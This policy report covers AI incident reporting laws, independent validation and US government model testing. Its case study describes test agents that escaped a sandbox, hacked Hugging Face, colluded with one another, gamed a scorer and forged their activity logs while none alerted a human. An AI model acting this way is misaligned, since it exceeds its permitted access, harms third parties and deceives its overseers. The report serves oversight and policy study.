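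The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. No alert had become public by early December, but the panel could have sent one privately, since Article 90 does not require publication. The United States and Britain have no equivalent power, though their government testers can warn ministers or the White House.

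### Whistleblowers and other private tips

Tips matter most where officials have no other way to check what companies tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic means of verifying compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who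 uses it. If a covered employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* objects that this definition leaves out most people who work at AI companies, and that the law protects reports about only four kinds of incident. The first point is correct, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The second is overstated, because SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger before any incident has happened.

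New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European Commission runs a confidential online tool for technology workers and another for users to report suspected breaches. California's portal takes reports from both developers and the public, but the emergency office has to review only those from developers.

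Companies sometimes report themselves to governments. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public in July. The two companies also told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them in December 2026.

### One incident under each set of rules

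Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills in an environment that should have no internet access. The agent finds a way out, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. The developer's staff notice the next morning. The developer counts as a frontier developer under both state laws and has signed the EU code. The table shows whom it would have to tell, and how that changes if the agent also deceived its monitors or if someone got hurt.

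| | Break-in only | Agent also deceived its developer's monitors | Break-in causes bodily injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York (from January 2027) | Probably nobody | Probably the Department of Financial Services office within 72 hours, on the same condition | Probably the same office within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
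| European Union | Probably the AI Office, within 5 days | Probably the AI Office, within 5 days | Probably the AI Office, within 5 days for the breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health |
| US federal AI law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| British AI law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to a CalMatters transcript. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The emergency office replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's agents had forged some of their activity logs, so one could argue that the break-in fell under the law's deception category. Whether it did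 depends on what counts as a "materially increased" risk, which the statute does not define.

The European answer is only "probably" because the AI Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The duty would be clearer if the agent ran on a released model. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Yet Financial Express describes the companies' briefings in July as voluntary.

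SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the company whose server the agent entered. That company may have its own reporting duties. If the files held personal data, it would usually have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under EU or British law. If it is listed in the United States, it must disclose the incident within four business days of judging it material. But the company may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

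### Should reporting be compulsory?

The case for requiring companies to report is that they otherwise choose what governments learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Required reports would give them better evidence sooner. Officials could also compare incidents across companies and notice patterns that no single developer can see. If every company must report, a candid one does not take all the bad publicity while its rivals stay quiet.

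The events of 2026 support both sides. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. This is plausible, given how little an SB 53 report has to contain. But voluntary disclosure seems to work best when someone outside the company already knows about the incident. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website, became public only in September, when Reuters tied it to OpenAI.

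A common objection is that firms will report too much. American banks and other financial businesses file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because a firm risks a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one. Officials can then struggle to find the reports that matter. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a rule that covered every escape from a test environment should still produce a manageable number of reports, although one that covered every jailbreak might produce too many. The risk of excessive reporting is a reason to define near misses carefully, but a weak reason to require reports only after someone is injured.

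Reports can also leak, and a report that explains how an agent got past a company's defences would help a criminal. Exempting reports from public records laws, limiting access to them and leaving technical details out of the first report all reduce this risk. However, other companies cannot fix a weakness they have not heard of. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, addresses this problem by collecting confidential reports, removing identifying details and publishing the lessons.

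The most serious worry is that firms will stop looking for incidents, because a duty that begins when they discover one gives them a reason not to look. Healthcare provides some evidence of how much a reporting system can miss. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' own systems had captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff misunderstood what counted as harm. The study covered reporting inside hospitals and does not show that anyone deliberately avoided finding harm, but it suggests that a system with unclear rules about what to report can miss most of the relevant cases.

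To get more incidents reported, governments can require companies to look for them. OpenAI itself now wants SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governments can also lower the standard of proof for reporting. American drug makers must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days even if they doubt that the drug caused it. Or governments can protect those who report their own mistakes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 has no such protection for companies that report incidents.

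Industry groups also object to different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The objection has some force, because a single incident may fall under three definitions, with deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days. California and New York have partly addressed this by allowing their agencies to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, which in California must be substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress has not yet passed such a rule.

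## Independent validation

Officials often cannot tell from an AI company's report alone whether it describes a danger accurately. The company may have made a mistake or left out evidence that makes it look bad. Independent validation is meant to catch both problems.

### Validation and similar checks

People often use the following words as if they meant the same thing, but they describe different checks:

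- Replication means running a test again to see whether the result recurs. The original team can do this, and may repeat its own mistake.
- Peer review means that other experts read the method and the argument. They usually take the data as given.
- An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover a developer's whole operation, including models it uses only internally.
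- A second opinion is another expert's judgement of the same evidence.

A second opinion or a replication can count as independent validation if outsiders with no stake in the result do the work. How much it proves depends on which errors they could find. In March, for example, the testing organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and other internal material, so it could give a second opinion on the reasoning, but it did not replicate the work.

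An independent review can still find fault with a company's argument. In May, METR published a review of another Anthropic argument, which concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. That is different from finding that the risk is high, and an official who confused the two would be overreacting.

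The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, writes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supplement the developer's expertise. Supplementing expertise is useful but is not validation. If a company brings in biologists to run a test its own staff cannot run, the biologists produce a new finding that someone else still has to check.

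### What makes a validator independent

Independence has at least four parts, and an assessor can have some without the others.

The most familiar threat to an assessor's independence is being paid by the company it assesses. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing, which gave it a strong reason not to upset the client. Donations avoid this problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls them unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make it harder for one company to punish an assessor for a harsh report, though assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding.

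A developer that is free to choose its assessor can pick a lenient one or quietly replace a strict one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

The assessor then needs access. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that this access shapes the assessor's whole method. Someone who sees 80 files that the company selected can confirm that those files are genuine and still miss the important ones. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two.

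As with incident reports, some details of an evaluation are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators state what they were testing for and in what context. According to UK AISI's summary, they would still withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons. Deciding who judges what is sensitive is harder, because a company can also use secrecy to hide something embarrassing.

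### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by having an agent exploit a specified flaw in a program. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service, and they found flaws in that service that let them reach the internet.

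OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide it can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have gained administrator control of the package service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
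| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

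The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July its incident response leaders had not grasped how significant the communication between agents was. A source told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about its agents.

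OpenAI and Hugging Face validated each other's findings when they made the connection, although neither set out to do so. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Each company had collected its evidence before it knew about the other's, so a mistake in one set of logs could hardly explain the match.

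No such match supports OpenAI's account of what happened inside its own systems or why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI brought in outsiders for this, including CrowdStrike, a security company it asked to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, so officials should treat its work as a professional check done on OpenAI's behalf.

### METR's assessment

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment but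 used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. In that week about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, shared over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased internal model ran roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

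Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none did.

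The assessment changed the explanation of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) first said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They classified about 60 percent as mainly wanting to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because the researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, but an agent that studies how a test will catch it is more worrying than one that looks up the answers.

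Some agents also tried to make the records of their own actions misleading. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely people. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed better-concealed attempts.

#### How access changed the result

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts it had selected, and later another 200. On the second visit, the researchers tested whether these transcripts were enough. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

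OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. This time the researchers could identify the agent behind 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They learned only on this third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, the public report would have missed this finding, one of its most important, even though every transcript in it was genuine.

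#### What the assessment left out

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The researchers did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Some of these questions matter most in the lawsuits and official inquiries that followed.

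The team could not run the internal model that drove the attack. OpenAI had restricted access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the team could not rerun the events with different instructions to see what caused the behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It cut details of how the internal model was trained and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing else OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

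The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, which is perhaps the oddest limitation of their work. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

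In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Others objected to the narrow scope and the small team. These are serious objections to the terms of the investigation, but they are weaker as objections to its findings, because many of the findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, and OpenAI provided much more data when the researchers showed that the first set was incomplete.

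An official could reasonably rely on the assessment as evidence of what the agents did that week. It would be a mistake to cite it as proof that OpenAI's own technical report is accurate, because the researchers did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check it.

### How much a second test adds

In the earlier example, 135 of 1,000 models tested positive for a serious flaw, but only 40 of them, about 30 percent, had it.

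Suppose that another team tests the same 135 models with a different method that has the same error rates, catching 80 percent of flaws and giving a false alarm for 10 percent of sound models. On average it will catch 32 of the 40 flawed models and give a false alarm for 9.5 of the 95 sound ones. The chance that a model with two positive results has the flaw is then

P(flaw | two positives) = 32 / (32 + 9.5) ≈ 0.77

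A second positive result therefore raises the probability from about 30 percent to about 77 percent, while a negative one lowers it to about 9 percent. This means validation can also protect a company from an unjustified restriction.

The calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. If the tests share a weakness that causes half of the first test's false alarms to recur, the second team will wrongly flag 47.5 of the 95 sound models. The probability is then only 32 / (32 + 47.5), or about 40 percent. If the second test always gives the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 30 percent however many teams run it.

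Separate AI tests often share weaknesses. Two laboratories using ExploitGym would both give agents impossible tasks, and might both overestimate how often a model cheats in ordinary work. Two teams using the same model to grade answers would both miss the same errors it misses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, addresses this problem in *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance recommends that outside evaluators compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample and, where possible, inspect test questions by hand.

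The evidence about the break-in varies in the same way. METR's researchers worked from OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hugging Face used its own logs of more than 17,000 events and analysed them with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its evidence does not depend on OpenAI's records or METR's work, but it covers only what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems.

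### Other possible validators

CAISI, UK AISI and rival AI companies can also check a developer's claims. They differ from METR on each part of independence:

| | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, on the break-in | METR, apart from OpenAI's free credits | OpenAI | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | The researchers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
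| CAISI | US government | The government, if the developer agrees | Often models with reduced safeguards | The government, within its agreement with the developer |
| UK AISI | British government | The government, if the developer agrees | Often models before release, but not always the final version | UK AISI, within its agreement with the developer |
| A rival company | The rival | The two companies | Usually models that are already public | Each company |

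CAISI is better placed than METR to connect a test result with secret intelligence about what attackers can do. It can also find problems that a developer has missed. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and used them in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI's agreements do not entitle it to the logs of an incident inside a company.

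UK AISI has provided some separate evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in. Its tests had shown that the model could carry out long, complex attacks on simulated networks, which OpenAI cited when it announced the break-in. In UK AISI's own July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions against real targets. This makes it less likely that the model's part in the Hugging Face attack was peculiar to OpenAI's set-up. UK AISI's evidence does not cover the internal model, which did most of the damage.

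A rival company has the skill and computing power to check an assessment, and could have analysed the transcripts with a model that took no part in the attack. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. But a rival gains from a bad result, and it may also be lenient with a competitor that will test its models next. OpenAI would not let METR publish details of how it trained the internal model, so it is very unlikely to show them to Anthropic. A rival is therefore most useful for repeating a specific test on a public model, where others can check its work.

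### Whether only a government can validate a finding

Some people believe that only a government can validate findings of this importance. The claim is strongest where the evidence is secret. Judging whether a model would give real help to someone building a nuclear weapon may require classified design information, which a private assessor cannot see without government clearance. A government also does not need the developer's money, so offending the developer does not threaten its survival.

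Security is another argument for having governments do the assessments, because an assessor with access to unreleased models is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. They failed, and METR strengthened its security. But governments also lose sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken records from background checks on more than 20 million people.

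Those who favour private assessors reply that a government can also have a stake in the answer. It may want its own country's companies to succeed, or want a reason to restrict one of them. UK AISI was no more independent than OpenAI when it reported on its own July incident. Brundage and colleagues add that governments may lack the technical expertise and speed to do all the checking themselves, and CAISI's small budget supports this concern. METR's public criticism of Anthropic shows that a private assessor can disagree with a company that gives it access.

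The claim is therefore right about findings that rest on classified evidence, but too broad as a general rule. Hugging Face, a private company, established that an AI agent had attacked it before anyone in government had published anything about the incident. Private assessors do lack the power to make a company hand over its records. CAISI and UK AISI lack it too, so moving validation to these existing government testers would not fix this.

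Governments could instead guarantee the access and leave much of the technical work to specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body that would hold AI auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. They model it on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a closer model for investigating incidents. When an aircraft crashes, the manufacturer's engineers help the board establish the facts, but they take no part in its analysis, and the board decides what to publish. Under similar rules, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could have followed the agents' activity back to May and forward to 19 July without OpenAI's permission.

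## Secrecy and political control over government testing

Government testers work under officials who can keep a finding secret or replace the people who produced it. People often confuse this with the control a developer has over a private assessor such as METR, which depends on the developer for access.

Publication concerns who can read a finding. Testers may publish everything, publish a summary without the sensitive details, or share results only with the developer and a few agencies. Political control concerns whom the testers answer to. It is strong when the officials who decide what to do about a model can also hire, dismiss, fund or overrule the people who test it. Any combination is possible:

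| | Mostly public findings | Secret findings |
|---|---|---|
| Testers answer to the decision-makers | CAISI until June 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA), under Executive Order 14409 |
| Testers answer to someone else | The National Transportation Safety Board, on air crashes | The Government Accountability Office, in its classified reports |

The safety board makes recommendations to a separate regulator, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress.

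### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cyber defence, but section 3 covers testing frontier models and section 4 covers criminal enforcement. Section 3 gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing scheme. The Department of War acts through its National Security Agency (NSA). NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

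The scheme starts with a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A model that is poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The director of the NSA then sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order's text does not specify who applies the threshold to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to be the director's job too, which is the natural reading, since the order names nobody else.

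The remaining steps are voluntary for the developer. It can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can, for example, find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

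Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October. In August it asks whether the model is covered, the NSA says yes, and government testers get access on 1 September. They find that the model can break into software the banks use. They can warn the developer and the banks, but nothing in section 3 lets them postpone the release.

Under the order, officials may not treat section 3 as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit before a company develops or releases a model. But section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could sue an agency for exceeding its statutory powers but could not rely on the order.

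### What changed from the May draft

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony when Trump cancelled it after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The May draft allowed government access for up to 90 days, which the June order cut to 30. Both versions included the bar on licensing, so it did not result from the lobbying.

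Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could fit the government's tests alongside their other pre-release work, Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* reported. He also wrote that the scheme should apply only to big jumps in cyber capability, not to every new version. The order contains no such exception, so whether the scheme is limited in this way depends on where the NSA director sets a threshold that the public cannot see.

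Thirty days is generous by current standards, since Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. But METR's researchers did not learn until their third visit that OpenAI's agents had falsified records, so testers with less time may miss problems.

Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the order's voluntary nature a fiction. Both have a point. A company may legally refuse to take part, but the government buys AI services and controls exports, so refusing could be expensive.

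### CAISI in 2026

CAISI was already testing frontier models when Trump signed the order. It had been the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus towards AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Burns had little time to produce any findings, so the episode is evidence that the White House controlled who ran the testing, but not that it interfered with a result.

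The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but CAISI still didn't have one in November.

The White House also began to control what CAISI published. In May, it had CAISI take down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect. These details come from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI lobbied to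 preserve CAISI's role, but its motive may not have been concern for independent testing. Analysts thought companies might fear that security officials would slow their releases.

Despite the halt, the government released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. It found that this Chinese model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber attacks. If officials publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models but not about American ones, readers will get a skewed picture even if every report is accurate.

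#### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, but the official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it before a White House briefing the next day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies outside the briefing had to consider volunteering for a process they could not read about. Most open-source developers were in this position, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

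Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

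In its reply of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The claim of privilege looks doubtful if it rests on the protection for internal deliberations, because that mainly covers advice given before a decision and this document appears to be the final policy. But a judge who accepts that parts of the document are classified will probably let the government withhold those parts.

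#### Reporting to the White House

CAISI was renamed CAISSI in September. Under the plan reported in October, its three senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters's summary of a story in The Information, so White House involvement was not new.

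On 8 November ABC News, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, and an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell who is giving it instructions. This was still the latest public account in early December.

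#### Budget

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which would be about $80 million. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The loan explains most of the difference between the two ratios. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

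The difference may affect what the testers find. The developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately.

### The case for secrecy

The White House argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information. A spokesperson added that it does not have to publish everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The main argument for secrecy is that a published finding can help attackers. It runs roughly as follows:

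1. The finding contains something that an attacker could use.
2. Attackers do not already know it and could not easily discover it.
3. They could use it before anyone fixes the problem.
4. Secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.

A working attack on a web browser clearly meets the first condition. A score on a set of hacking tasks does not help anyone break into a computer, though a criminal may use it to choose which model to steal or jailbreak. Developers often publish such results themselves. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had built a working attack on a browser, so attackers would learn little from a government report that Astra is good at hacking.

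The third premise depends on how quickly someone can fix the problem. OpenAI needed no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and describing them after that would have helped an attacker little. But nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for GLM-5.2, which is open-weight, than for most American models, even though the government published its assessment of GLM-5.2.

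Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Doc McConnell, a former official at the federal cyber security agency CISA, told Federal News Network that classified benchmarks and nondisclosure rules would delay the new models from reaching people who could use them for defence. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this delay, but only for those partners.

Governments have another good reason to keep some details of their tests secret. If the test questions become public, they may end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. A developer that knows the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

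These arguments justify withholding working attacks, test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the whole framework, which includes how a developer applies and what kinds of organisation can become partners. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes a similar distinction, although it also supports publishing the definition of a covered model. Whether to publish the partners' names is harder to decide, because a list would show hackers where to look for early access to a powerful model.

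Classification also cannot explain all of the secrecy. According to NIST, one of CAISI's tasks is to lead unclassified evaluations. Some of the results may include a developer's trade secrets, but withholding the rest is a policy choice.

### The case for closeness to the president

A finding can't influence a decision if the decision-makers don't hear about it in time. CAISI seems to have had this problem in June. It apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export restrictions, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Supporters of the new arrangement think that testers who work closer to the president would become more prominent and perhaps get more money. They also think these testers would know which decisions were coming and could run tests relevant to them.

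Testers need officials to listen to them, but working closely with those officials may not give them influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials while the White House was working out its response to Mythos, but this does not seem to have made CAISI's work decisive. CAISI's staff would also have to compete for attention with the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says the force reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

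The claim about money is weaker, because Congress sets CAISI's regular budget. When members of the House tried to authorise more money for it in June, a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. Proximity alone will not raise that limit, though the president's support might help.

The supporters have better evidence from Britain. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has more money and apparently more influence across government than CAISI. But UK AISI publishes unflattering results, including the report on its own incident in July. Its example therefore supports closeness to political leaders together with publication, a combination CAISI lacks.

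The argument also depends on testers reporting the same findings wherever they work. That is doubtful at an office whose director, Burns, left after four days. Staff who saw this happen may soften a warning without anyone asking them to.

### The case for publication and distance

Publishing a test lets outsiders correct its errors. The Federation of American Scientists objects that if the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. Mistakes in AI tests are common, and examples include ExploitGym's impossible tasks and the biology test that OpenAI retired. A similar flaw in the classified benchmark could put a company's model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the company would have no way to show why.

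The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers, and their secure facilities would let them check the benchmark without making it public. But the centres the Federation names already work under contract for the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the officials whose work they were checking than of the developers.

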